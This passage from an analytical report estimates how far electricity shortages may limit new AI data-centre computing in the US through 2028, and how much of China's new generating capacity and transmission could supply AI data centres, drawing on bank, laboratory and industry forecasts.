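| Computing moved to Asia (6 GW at 90%) | −5 | 38 |

By this reconstruction, the gap before workarounds is 86 GW, about twice the 44 GW of a year earlier. The 38 GW isn't comparable with the bank's August figure of 38 GW, which was the gap before workarounds. In February, Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) put the gap before workarounds at 49 GW, out of a need of 74 GW.

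The gap depends heavily on the forecast of chip sales. On the June figures, a 20 percent cut in chip shipments would reduce the power needed by 13.5 GW and the gap by more than a third. The bank's company forecasts are also hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. According to CNA, its analysts don't expect power to reduce Nvidia's or Broadcom's sales in 2027, although customers who couldn't power a third of their chips would presumably stop buying the excess. The bank may, though, expect the shortage to be worst in 2028. Scenari Economici points out that Morgan Stanley owns more than 1 percent of almost every company the study recommends, including suppliers that gain from a shortage.

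### Forecasts of electricity use

The main official forecast is the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published in June 2026 by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy. Its reference case has American data centres using 649 TWh in 2030. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts that at 11.8 percent of the country's electricity, up from about 4.5 percent now. The laboratory's range is 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Its researchers start from planned equipment shipments, then model how much power each device uses over a year and how much cooling it needs.

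EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from a research institute that serves the electricity industry, gives a range of 9 to 17 percent by 2030. EPRI based the range on data centres operating, under construction or announced in each state. It is 60 percent higher than EPRI's previous range.

Both forecasts can be used to check Morgan Stanley's estimate of the need, though neither measures a shortfall. American data centres used about 192 TWh in 2024, so Berkeley Lab's reference case implies another 457 TWh a year by 2030. That is a constant 52 GW, or about 70 GW of capacity running at three-quarters of full load. The top of the laboratory's range implies about 100 GW of capacity. Morgan Stanley expects a need of 116 GW by 2028.

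Some of that difference may be real, because chip forecasts rose after the laboratory finished its work. But Morgan Stanley's figure looks high. If data centres needed only 70 GW of new power through 2028, the American sources in the table above would supply all of it. Existing buildings may also have room for more chips. In Morgan Stanley's podcast *When a Data Center Comes to Town* (2026), a strategist at the bank says its analysts found some data centres using only 30 to 40 percent of their capacity.

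### Why requests for grid connections overstate demand

Estimates based on requests to connect to the grid are far larger than any of these. *Capital alone no longer clears a site* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Texas governor's office counted more than 474 GW of pending requests in August 2026, about 90 percent of them for data centres. Demand on ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, reached a record 85.9 GW in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI data centres in the world had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. The data-centre requests in Texas add up to about fourteen times that amount, and they will not all be built.

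Works in Progress explains that most American grid operators take connection requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue. A developer looking for a good site can therefore request connections for the same project in several locations, and can do so before it has any customers. Long waits encourage developers to file early, which makes the queue longer still. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests they have made since 2000, although that figure seems to describe mainly power plants. In October 2025 the Texas queue held 143.5 GW of data centres. Ten months later it held roughly three times as much, although construction had not tripled.

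Announcements are more reliable than requests, but they still overstate how much will be built. *Data center power*, by the investment company Janus Henderson, allows for permits, scarce equipment and other limits, and reduces 157 GW of announced capacity to 84.7 GW, or 54 percent, by 2030. Some of the other 46 percent would have failed even with plenty of power, so that figure is an upper limit on the effect of a shortage.

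### What holds up new power

Even a project that will go ahead can wait years for a connection. The grid operator first models the grid at the hour of highest demand and checks whether connecting the project would overload any line or transformer. It then estimates the cost of the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to pay. If a project drops out, the operator may have to repeat its study of every project behind it in the queue, because the upgrades that project would have paid for are no longer planned. For power plants that signed connection agreements in 2023, the median wait from request to agreement was 34 months, and most of the construction comes after that. Morgan Stanley estimates that large customers wait five to seven years in some regions.

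AI data centres are also difficult for the grid to supply. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that a server's power use during training can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and that all the servers in a training run change together. These swings can disturb the supply to neighbours, including hospitals, so the grid operator may ask for extra equipment.

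Equipment is scarce too. Newkirk and colleagues report multi-year backlogs for transformers, the special steel inside them, and high-voltage circuit breakers. Manufacturers quote waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines, depending on the model. Labour may be harder to expand than any of these. Morgan Stanley estimates that American crews can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas generation a year, and considers this a tighter limit than turbine production.

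Some of the strain now shows up in prices at the capacity auction run by PJM, the largest American grid operator. Suppliers there paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure future power, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, and PJM still couldn't buy as much as it expected to need. These results are evidence against the argument that America can build when it needs to, which rests partly on two decades of flat retail prices. ERCOT forecasts that it will not have enough power for the summer of 2028.

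Local opposition adds another kind of delay. Towns and counties have passed more than 300 moratoria on data centres since 2023, and restrictions now touch 40 states, according to Morgan Stanley. Most of the moratoria are pauses of about a year for impact studies. Goldman Sachs expects political opposition to have little effect in the near term. But opposition rises more than proportionally with project size, and it is worst for the sites that frontier developers want. Legislators are also setting limits by size. Lichtenberg cites a threshold of 50 MW in New York and proposed thresholds of 100 MW in Delaware and 20 MW in Maine, all far below the size of a gigawatt campus.

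Texas matters most because so many of the largest projects are there. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT to audit every data centre in the connection process. Developers must disclose their electricity needs, on-site generation, water use, owners and public subsidies. Morgan Stanley expects the audit to disrupt timing in the near term without reducing demand much. It could help serious projects if it removes speculative ones from the process. In July the regulator in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, ordered the utility Dominion Energy to charge large new customers for the substations and lines built for them. The order raises those customers' costs but doesn't stop them from connecting.

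### On-site gas and fuel cells

Epoch AI's researchers doubt that power is a serious bottleneck. Whether they are right depends on how quickly the workarounds can deliver power and how many gigawatts they can supply in total.

On-site gas generation has the best record for speed. When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site to use until the utility finished its upgrades. Operators can also use reciprocating engines, which resemble very large car engines, or fuel cells. A site with no grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns, which adds to the cost.

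That cost is small compared with the value idle chips lose. According to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Waggs, a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses about $10,000 of electricity a year and loses about $40,000 in value. Waiting two more years to save 30 percent on power would therefore lose three dollars of hardware value for every dollar saved.

Installing enough on-site generation is a bigger problem. Morgan Stanley expects 22 GW of on-site turbines and engines through 2028, at 90 percent odds. If crews can install 10 to 20 GW of gas generation a year, they can install 20 to 40 GW in 2027 and 2028, and utilities will want some of it for ordinary power plants. So the bank's 22 GW is possible but would take at least half of what crews can install. At that rate, the 130 GW of on-site generation that Rabobank counted in proposals would take crews into the 2030s.

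Signed contracts for on-site power are a better guide than proposals, and they show real but modest growth. Solaris, which installs gas turbines at customers' sites, had 3.2 GW under long-term contract by the end of October 2026, including a 15-year deal for about 900 MW signed that month, according to *Bloom Energy-Aktie vorn*. Bloom Energy's third-quarter revenue rose 138 percent from a year earlier, to about $1.24 billion. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centres would get power on site, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

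Morgan Stanley's strategists recommend generating power on site partly because a data centre off the grid can't raise its neighbours' electricity bills. But neighbours complain about the noise and air pollution from its turbines, which need air permits that a grid connection wouldn't require. Opponents can challenge those permits, so a developer that has bought turbines may still have to wait to run them.

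### Solar panels and batteries

Newkirk and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, published the most detailed comparison of these options in November 2026. They modelled AI data centres across the continental US and gave each one four possible power systems:

- a grid connection
- a gas plant with diesel backup and no grid connection
- solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC), as the grid does
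- solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC), which is what panels produce and chips use

The authors simulated each solar system hour by hour, using local weather, and sized every system to supply the same computing with the same reliability. A site with 100,000 chips of the H100 type needed about 131 MW at its peak. They then added the value of the computing lost while the developer waits for power:

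adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = lifetime cost per kilowatt-hour + value of computing lost during construction, per kilowatt-hour

The DC design costs 18 percent less than the AC design on average, or 9 cents less per kilowatt-hour, because it avoids repeated power conversion. Solar with batteries is rarely the cheapest way to make electricity, but the DC design is the cheapest option in 85 percent of American locations once lost computing is counted. That share falls to 55 percent if developers can get gas plants sooner. According to earlier work cited in the paper, permitting and building a solar site takes about two years, compared with four to seven for a new turbine and more than five for some grid connections.

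Their result makes sense even though the electricity is very expensive. The DC design saves 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18 percent, which implies that its power costs about 41 cents on average, more than twice the 16 cents that an average American household pays. For a 1 GW site running all year, the extra 25 cents comes to $2.2 billion. That is less than a tenth of the yearly revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect from such a site, so paying more for power now is better than waiting three years for cheaper power.

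The 85 percent is a share of places, though, and it comes from modelling each site separately, so it doesn't show how many solar data centres the country could build at once. If panels average 20 percent of their nameplate output, a data centre with 1 GW of steady demand needs at least 5 GW of them, before allowing for losses and winter. Ten data centres of that size would need at least 50 GW, about as much as the US added in generating capacity of all kinds in 2024. The result also depends on how long it takes to get gas turbines running. xAI started its first ones within months, and a developer who can do the same has less reason to choose solar. Morgan Stanley's list of workarounds includes no solar, which is probably too pessimistic, but a few gigawatts by 2028 looks more likely than tens.

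### Switching off at peak hours

A data centre that agreed to cut its power use at peak hours, in return for an earlier connection, would need little new equipment and lose almost no computing. Ostrovsky cites a potential of 76 GW from such agreements, nearly twice the 43 GW gap in Morgan Stanley's latest estimate. Almost half of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the hours in 2024.

Morgan Stanley's analysts dismiss the idea. They argue that utilities plan for the worst emergencies, such as a six-day winter storm. Data centres have diesel backup generators, but no American law lets them run these polluting machines for a week to keep AI services going. A six-day storm lasts 144 hours, while the 76 GW estimate assumes 22 hours of full shutdown a year.

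This objection is weaker for training than for chatbots. A developer can save a training run and resume it when the storm passes, so it doesn't need the diesel generators. Losing six days would reduce a year's computing by less than 2 percent, which is far better than waiting a year for a connection. The data centre could also stay on and cut its power use only enough to keep the grid within its limits.

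The main obstacle is that few utilities offer such connections. Texas lets power plants connect early if they accept having their output cut when lines are full, and Works in Progress credits this for the state's faster queue. In the other organised markets, most developers of power plants choose the slower, guaranteed connection because operators pay plants for being available at the peak. Extending the Texas approach to data centres across the country would take new rules from many regulators, who can't all act by 2028. A contribution of 5 to 10 GW by then would be a fraction of the theoretical 76 GW, but more than the bank expects from nuclear sites.

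### Spreading a training run over several sites

Splitting a training run between data centres lets a developer use power that is too scattered for a single campus, such as a spare 300 MW in one place and 500 MW in another, but it doesn't add any electricity. Epoch AI's sketch of a 10 GW run uses a dozen sites of about 830 MW each. Sites that large would still face long connection studies and be far above the state thresholds of 20 to 100 MW. Staying below 100 MW would take more than a hundred sites, each with its own building, staff and network links.

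The method could therefore help a developer limited by the power available at a single site, but not an industry that is short of power everywhere. Developers have been slow to use it for their largest runs, which suggests they can still get the big sites they want. It may matter more around 2028 if campuses of several gigawatts prove too hard to connect or too unpopular to build.

### What developers have managed to build

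The largest data centres have kept growing despite these delays. Epoch AI's Axel Campos and Ben Cottier found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a roughly sixfold increase over the period. Epoch AI also estimated in April 2026 that OpenAI's Stargate project would pass 9 GW by 2029, though only 0.3 GW was running at the time. Six American sites were under construction in addition to the first one at Abilene, Texas.

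A power shortage had not stopped the leading developers by late 2026. This is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because one company can keep building by taking turbines and grid connections that others wanted. Morgan Stanley's analysts think this is already happening. In The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power*, they say that large companies with strong credit are getting power sooner and could squeeze out the rest. The analysts expect big technology firms and specialist cloud companies to account for about 94 percent of the capacity added worldwide in 2026.

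The trend will be harder to sustain, because the record at the end of 2028 would have to be more than six times that of September 2026. The shortage may also be getting worse, since Morgan Stanley's September estimate rises from 32 GW through 2028 to 68 GW by 2029. However, McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that companies are building data centres at a rate that needs almost 30 GW a year. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 30 GW of ordinary supply, from construction and the grid together, covers three years, so it may be too low.

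### How much computing the shortage could hold back by 2028

The table of Morgan Stanley's October estimate implies that American data centres can get about 73 GW of new power through 2028, including the workarounds but not computing moved abroad. The fraction held back then depends on the need:

fraction held back = (need − power available) ÷ need

The bank now estimates a need of 116 GW, up from 97 GW. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies growth closer to 80 GW. The power available could be 10 GW lower if crews install only half of the on-site gas, or 10 GW higher if flexible connections and solar contribute and utilities connect sites a little faster.

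| Need through 2028 | 63 GW available | 73 GW available | 83 GW available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GW | 21% | 9% | 0% |
| 97 GW | 35% | 25% | 14% |
| 116 GW | 46% | 37% | 28% |

The corners of the table are the least likely outcomes because they combine the most favourable or unfavourable guesses. A reasonable range for the shortfall is 10 to 40 percent of the computing that companies plan to add in the US by 2028, with about 25 percent as the best single guess. The range excludes running data centres because they already have power.

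The leading developers would probably lose less than that, perhaps 10 to 25 percent. They can outbid smaller companies for turbines, move their newest chips to sites that have power, and give up old chips first, so their computing would fall by a smaller percentage than their power supply. If everyone else absorbs most of the shortage, even a large national shortfall could delay frontier AI by only a few months.

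## How much of China's new electricity can reach AI data centres

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, more than ten times what the US had added the year before. AI data centres can use only a fraction of it, because most of it is solar and wind, whose output depends on the weather, and because factories, homes and vehicles also need more electricity every year.

### What China has built and what it plans to build

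The 543 GW is an official figure from the National Energy Administration (NEA), China's power regulator. Bloomberg reported it in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Growth rates from the NEA's annual statistics, which gmt8press' *National Energy Administration* (2026) relays, imply that about 314 GW was solar and 119 GW was wind. That leaves about 110 GW for coal, gas, nuclear, hydropower and everything else. The China Electricity Council, the industry's association, counts 550 GW, four-fifths of it wind and solar, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026).

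China's generating capacity grew more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, when it rose 16.1 percent. It reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, 10.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Solar accounts for most of the slowdown. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) gives about 124 GW of new solar in the first ten months, against 314 GW in the whole of 2025. In June 2025 the government stopped guaranteeing new wind and solar plants a fixed price, and developers had rushed to finish projects before the change. The China Electricity Council still expects about 400 GW of new capacity of all kinds in 2026, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026).

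Projections of how much generating capacity China will add in the five years to 2030 differ by more than a factor of two. The government's 15th Five-Year Plan sets a target of 1,500 GW, or 300 GW a year, little more than half of what China built in 2025. BNEF's base case, published by Bloomberg in February, is more than 3,400 GW, or 680 GW a year, a quarter above the 2025 record.

Chinese planners tend to set targets they expect to beat. In 2020 they promised 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030, and China passed that in 2024. BNEF's base case models what companies would build if they chose the cheapest technologies, and it predates most of the 2026 slowdown. BNEF also usually counts solar panels by their direct-current rating, which is higher than the power they deliver to the grid. China added about 410 GW in the twelve months to October 2026. Five years at that pace would add about 2,000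 GW, which is probably a better estimate than either the planners' target or BNEF's base case.

### Converting nameplate to firm capacity

Firm capacity from the 2025 additions depends on how much each type of plant can supply when demand is highest, which in China is often a hot summer evening. The shares in this table are rough assumptions:

| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Share available at the peak | Firm capacity (GW) |
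|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 314 | 0–5% | 0–16 |
| Wind | 119 | 5–15% | 6–18 |
| Coal, gas, nuclear, hydro and other | 110 | 80–90% | 88–99 |
| Total | 543 | | about 95–130 |

About a fifth of the new capacity is firm. Similarly, the China Electricity Council expected more than 400 GW of new plants in 2026 to provide only about 100 GW of effective capacity, about as much as it expected peak demand to grow (廖, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). Batteries can move some solar power from noon to the evening, so these capacity estimates may be slightly low.

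The same method puts the Five-Year Plan's 1,500 GW at 450 to 500 GW of firm capacity, nearly all of it from the third of the target that isn't renewable. If China beats the target by installing more solar panels, the extra panels will add hardly any firm capacity.

Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 and produced 22 percent of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). On average they ran at about a sixth of their capacity. At that rate, the 433 GW added in 2025 would generate about 620 TWh a year, the equivalent of 71 GW running constantly. Data centres can use this electricity if something else supplies them on still nights, and in China that is usually coal.

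David Fishman, an analyst at the consultancy Lantau Group, told Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, that China's reserve margin (its capacity beyond peak demand) has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 15 percent on American grids. The comparison is misleading if, as seems likely, the Chinese figure includes wind and solar at or near their full nameplate capacity, because American grid operators count only what they expect each plant to deliver at the peak.

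A like-for-like margin would be much smaller. Excluding wind and solar, China had about 2,120 GW of capacity at the end of October 2026, of which perhaps 80 to 85 percent, or 1,700 to 1,800 GW, is available at any one time. The China Electricity Council expected demand to peak at 1,570 to 1,630 GW in 2026, so the margin is about 100 to 200 GW, or 6 to 13 percent. The margin is this thin for only a few hours a year. Average demand is about 1,200 GW, so hundreds of gigawatts of coal plants are idle or running below full output at most other times. Fishman expects China to use them for data centres if renewable projects can't keep up, though he calls this "not preferable".

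### How much other customers will take

China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5 percent more than in 2024, according to 中国信息报 (2026), the newspaper of the national statistics bureau. The increase was about 490 TWh, almost three times what all of China's data centres used. Industry took nearly half of the increase, and services and households took the other half. 丁 and colleagues report that new wind, solar and biomass generation covered 97 percent of the increase. New clean power is therefore just about keeping up with demand, and the spare capacity is mostly older coal plants that could run for more hours.

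The official projection is that computing centres will use about 800 TWh in 2030, up from 170 TWh in 2025. Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos* attributes the projection to Wang Hongzhi, the head of the NEA. The 630 TWh increase is equivalent to a constant load of 72 GW, and would be more than a fifth of the growth in China's electricity use if the total keeps rising 5 percent a year.

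The projection looks too high. BNEF expects data centres to use only 2 percent of China's electricity in 2030, or about 265 TWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 950 TWh for all the world's data centres that year, according to *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review. If China used 800 TWh of that, only 150 TWh would remain for the rest of the world, but Berkeley Lab expects 649 TWh in the US alone.

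China's announced projects also fall short of the official figure. If every data centre that SemiAnalysis counted in China as operating, under construction, planned or announced were open, the country would have 74 GW of IT power. At three-quarters of full load and a PUE of 1.2, they would use about 580 TWh a year. The official figure may cover more kinds of computing than the others, or officials may be using it to tell grid companies to build.

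Even 800 TWh would fit within China's plans. At 5 percent annual growth, the country would use about 13,200 TWh in 2030. 800 TWh is 6 percent of that, matching the share the government gives, so the expected growth already seems to include computing. Peak demand would rise by 80 to 95 GW a year and the plan would add 90 to 100 GW of firm capacity, keeping the margin near its present 100 to 200 GW.

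Goldman Sachs's forecast of 400 GW of spare capacity in 2030 is at least twice as high. The bank may expect slower growth in other demand, or more help from batteries. Its figure is also sensitive to small errors in forecast demand growth, because one extra percentage point each year from 2027 would add about 75 GW to peak demand by 2030. Even if spare capacity is well below 400 GW, China could supply data centres with about 70 GW of additional constant power by 2030 without leaving other customers short, provided that most new centres are in the north and west, where the surplus is.

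### How the power moves

Much of China's wind, sunshine and coal is in the north and west, and most of its people and factories are in the east. Grid companies connect them with ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose less energy on the way. The power a line carries is its voltage times its current, and the heat it wastes depends on the square of the current:

power lost = (power carried ÷ voltage)² × resistance of the line

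Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power and cuts the loss to a quarter. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, reports that China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service by July 2026, and that lines between its regions could carry more than 380 GW. Ding (丁) and colleagues report that regions sent each other 998 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 114 GW, about 30 percent of the lines' capacity. The lines have spare capacity at most hours, but probably much less when eastern cities need power most.

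*Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng 2026) reports that China plans to have 420 GW of transmission capacity between regions by 2030. If that figure and the 380 GW count the same lines, the 40 GW increase would carry little more than half of the 72 GW in the official projection. Andy Xie, an independent economist in Shanghai, estimates that sending power from the western deserts to the eastern industrial belt can easily double its cost (Xie 2026, *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*).

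Fibre-optic cables are much cheaper to build than power lines, so China's government wants to move data instead of electricity. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme began in 2022 and set up eight national computing hubs. New data centres in these hubs must get more than 80 percent of their power from green sources, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. But the IEA estimates that coal still supplies about 70 percent of the electricity Chinese data centres use.

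Beijing Review puts the combined cost of building and running a data centre in western China at 50 to 70 percent of the cost in the east. That figure can't include the chips, which cost the same everywhere and make up most of an AI site's cost. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction costs about 20 percent less around Ulanqab than in China's largest cities.

#### Power markets and wasted wind

Local governments used to decide how much each power plant ran and what it earned. Generators now sell more of their output in provincial markets, where a large customer such as a data centre can sign a contract with a particular plant. Market trading came to 23.8 trillion kWh between 2021 and 2025, up from 10.7 trillion in the previous five years, according to *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). That is about half of the electricity China used from 2021 to 2025. The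 government wants a single national market, but provinces still run most of the trading, and a province that is short of power in August has little reason to sell electricity to its neighbours.

Grid operators sometimes curtail wind and solar farms, ordering them to cut output because local customers can't use it and the power lines out of the area are full. China's power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 每经网's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Curtailment probably explains some of the fall. But solar panels run for fewer hours than other plants, so the average drops as their share grows, and coal plants are also running less.

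A data centre beside the wind farms could use power that would otherwise be lost. Each percentage point of China's wind and solar output is about 23 TWh a year, enough to run a 2.7 GW data centre continuously. But operators curtail most when the sun is strong or the wind is high, so a data centre would still need batteries or the grid for the remaining hours.

#### Direct supply

Some projects avoid the public grid. In May 2026, China started its first large project to supply renewable power straight to data centres, at Zhongwei in the north-western region of Ningxia. It has 500 MW of solar panels, and its developers plan to add 1.5 GW of wind. Envision's Galaxy campus at Ulanqab could eventually draw up to 3 GW. Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* reports that SemiAnalysis expects the campus to run largely independently of the public grid, with its own wind and solar farms,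 separate power lines and large batteries. The first two phases will be less independent, since Envision aims to cover only a little over 60 percent of their needs with wind.

Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the Financial Times that connecting power plants directly to data centres cuts costs because companies avoid transmission fees. Such arrangements are easier in western Inner Mongolia, which has its own grid company, Mengxi, while State Grid serves most of the country. Officials in the region have let some developers make these direct connections.

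### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing, used to be best known for potatoes. The region had 117 GW of wind capacity in June 2026, nearly four times as much as the United Kingdom, and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants, mostly coal. Fishman thinks it may have the largest local power surplus in the world.

Data centres in Ulanqab pay about 0.358 yuan (5.3 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Világgazdaság. Companies pay more than 0.60 yuan (9 cents) in many large Chinese cities and about 0.80 yuan (12 cents) in Beijing. Ulanqab's average temperature is about 4°C, so operators can cool their servers with outside air for nearly ten months a year. Xataka reports a power usage effectiveness (total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use) below 1.15.

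Companies have responded quickly, and the city's signed data centre projects rose from 84 at the end of 2025 to 109 by October 2026. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) reports that a single development zone had 22 projects under construction, with nearly 30,000 workers. Huawei, Alibaba, Apple and ByteDance have a presence there. DeepSeek plans a site of about 1 GW that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

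Companies have committed 15 GW of computing capacity to Ulanqab, according to an executive who didn't want to be named. That is more than half of what all of China operates now, but very little of it exists yet. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 TWh in 2025, an average of about 0.5 GW.

The money committed by the end of 2025 also falls well short of what 15 GW would cost. 東洋経済オンライン's *｢AIデータセンター｣が中国･内モンゴルの草原地帯に集積する背景* puts the investment in the first 84 projects at more than 500 billion yuan, or about $74 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger will cost $13.3 billion for 351 MW of IT power, or $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $74 billion would pay for about 2 GW, including chips. Without chips, it would pay for perhaps 6 GW of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

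If companies did build all 15 GW, the data centres would use about 100 TWh a year at three-quarters of full load, a sizeable part of the local surplus. 丁 and colleagues list Inner Mongolia among five provinces whose net exports of electricity exceeded 100 TWh in 2025, and its total was probably well above that. The region would need to build more plants, run its coal plants harder or send less power to provinces that rely on it. It can probably supply a few gigawatts of new data centres a year without much trouble.

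#### How fast companies build there

Világgazdaság reports that most data centres around Ulanqab take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 months in the US. Epoch AI's satellite images suggest a smaller difference. At VNET's campus in Ulanqab, the first building opened about 15 months after workers began clearing land in March 2024, and three more opened after 19 or 20 months. Epoch AI expects the western part of the campus to take about two years. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have averaged about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation.

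The quickest Chinese buildings therefore go up faster than is usual in America, but the slower ones take as long. China's larger advantage comes before construction starts. Fishman calls connecting a new data centre to the grid "a non-issue in China", unlike in the US. China also makes about 60 percent of the world's transformers, according to Zheng, so its builders are less likely to wait for the equipment that delays American projects.

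### Where the power is harder to use

Much of China's computing is still near the eastern cities, where electricity supply is tighter. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* finds that the most advanced sites are in the largest and richest cities, and that many western sites still do ordinary computing and storage. That is changing. AI accounts for more than 90 percent of Ulanqab's computing capacity, according to CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*.

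The China Electricity Council expected tight supplies in parts of eastern, central and south-western China in the summer of 2026, but thought transfers between provinces would cover nearly all of the shortfall. Shanghai's peak demand reached 42.2 GW in 2025, while its own power plants never produced more than 23.7 GW, according to 上海市经济信息化委's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026), so at least 44 percent of the power at the peak had to come from elsewhere. The peak also rose by about 1.9 GW in a year, so a 1 GW data centre would add more than half as much demand as a normal year's growth.

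Distance from users is only a small problem for chatbots. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal needs at least 3.5 milliseconds to go from Ulanqab to Beijing and back. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* reports that Alibaba measures about 4. Shanghai is about 1,300 km from Ulanqab and Shenzhen about 2,100 km, so the minimum round trips are 13 and 21 milliseconds. Those delays matter for online games and payments, but a chatbot usually takes far longer to start its answer. Alibaba is sending training work west and keeping the tasks that need the quickest responses in the east.

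Data centres built in the right place may still lack customers. China used only 36.8 percent of its AI computing capacity in 2025, according to an estimate from a government research academy cited by Xataka. Some of the idle capacity was in state-backed centres that local officials had built before they had users. But the figure is an average, and any data centre built to handle busy hours is partly idle the rest of the time. Demand has also grown since then. Világgazdaság reports that rental prices for chips were rising in late 2026, which wouldn't happen if good AI capacity were plentiful.

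Water may become a problem sooner than electricity in Inner Mongolia. Ulanqab is prone to drought, and an industry official warned of possible water problems as the cluster grows. On a visit in October 2026, President Xi Jinping called for closer coordination of computing, electricity and water. Cooling with outside air reduces the need for water but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether cheap electricity is decisive

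Xie thinks AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, so the contest between the two countries will depend on the price of running them. He calls electricity the main cost of AI services. If he were right, China's low electricity prices would be a serious advantage even without an American power shortage.

A common estimate of the Chinese price, which Zheng attributes to the *Washington Post*, is about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price. This is well below Ulanqab's 5.3 cents. Subsidies may explain the difference. Sinolytics reports that some provinces, including Inner Mongolia, cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips.

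Suppose a data centre draws a constant 1 GW, which is 8.76 billion kWh a year, and pays 3 cents in China or 8 cents in the US. The yearly saving is:

8.76 billion kWh × ($0.08 − $0.03) = about $440 million

That is a lot of money, but it is only about 1 percent of the $38 billion that it costs to build and equip a gigawatt site at Horinger's price. A comparison of yearly costs needs an estimate of how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. Applying the same proportions to $38 billion gives about $26 billion for hardware and $12 billion for everything else. If the hardware lasts five years and the rest fifteen, the yearly costs are:

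| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site ($ billion) | At 3 cents | At 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Electricity | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Electricity is about 4 percent of the total cost at the Chinese price and 10 percent at the American one, so the Chinese price reduces the total by less than 7 percent. ChinaTalk assumes that AI chips often last only three years, which would make electricity's share smaller. These figures leave out staff, interest and the power for cooling, but including them wouldn't make electricity the main cost.

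Less efficient chips also offset much of the saving from cheaper electricity. If Chinese chips need twice as much electricity for the same computing, running them on power at 3 cents costs as much as running American chips on power at 6 cents. Ulanqab's ordinary tariff of 5.3 cents is then equivalent to 10.6 cents, which is more than the American price.

Xie's argument works better for chips that a company already owns. Electricity is one of the few costs the company can avoid by switching them off, so cheap power makes old chips worth running for longer. Cheap power could also let Chinese companies charge slightly less for AI services, which might help them win customers abroad.

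The race to build the most capable model depends much more on when a developer can switch on its chips than on what it pays for electricity. At the $24 billion a year implied by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, the $440 million saved on electricity is worth less than a week of operation. A Chinese developer that gets its power a year earlier than an American one gains far more from the earlier start than from cheaper electricity, as long as it has the chips to use that power.

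## Whether China can turn electricity into frontier computing without the best chips

Chinese AI developers can buy chips from American companies, smugglers or Chinese chipmakers, the largest of which is Huawei. American export controls restrict all three sources, and the Chinese government adds its own limits because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips.

### What the export controls cover

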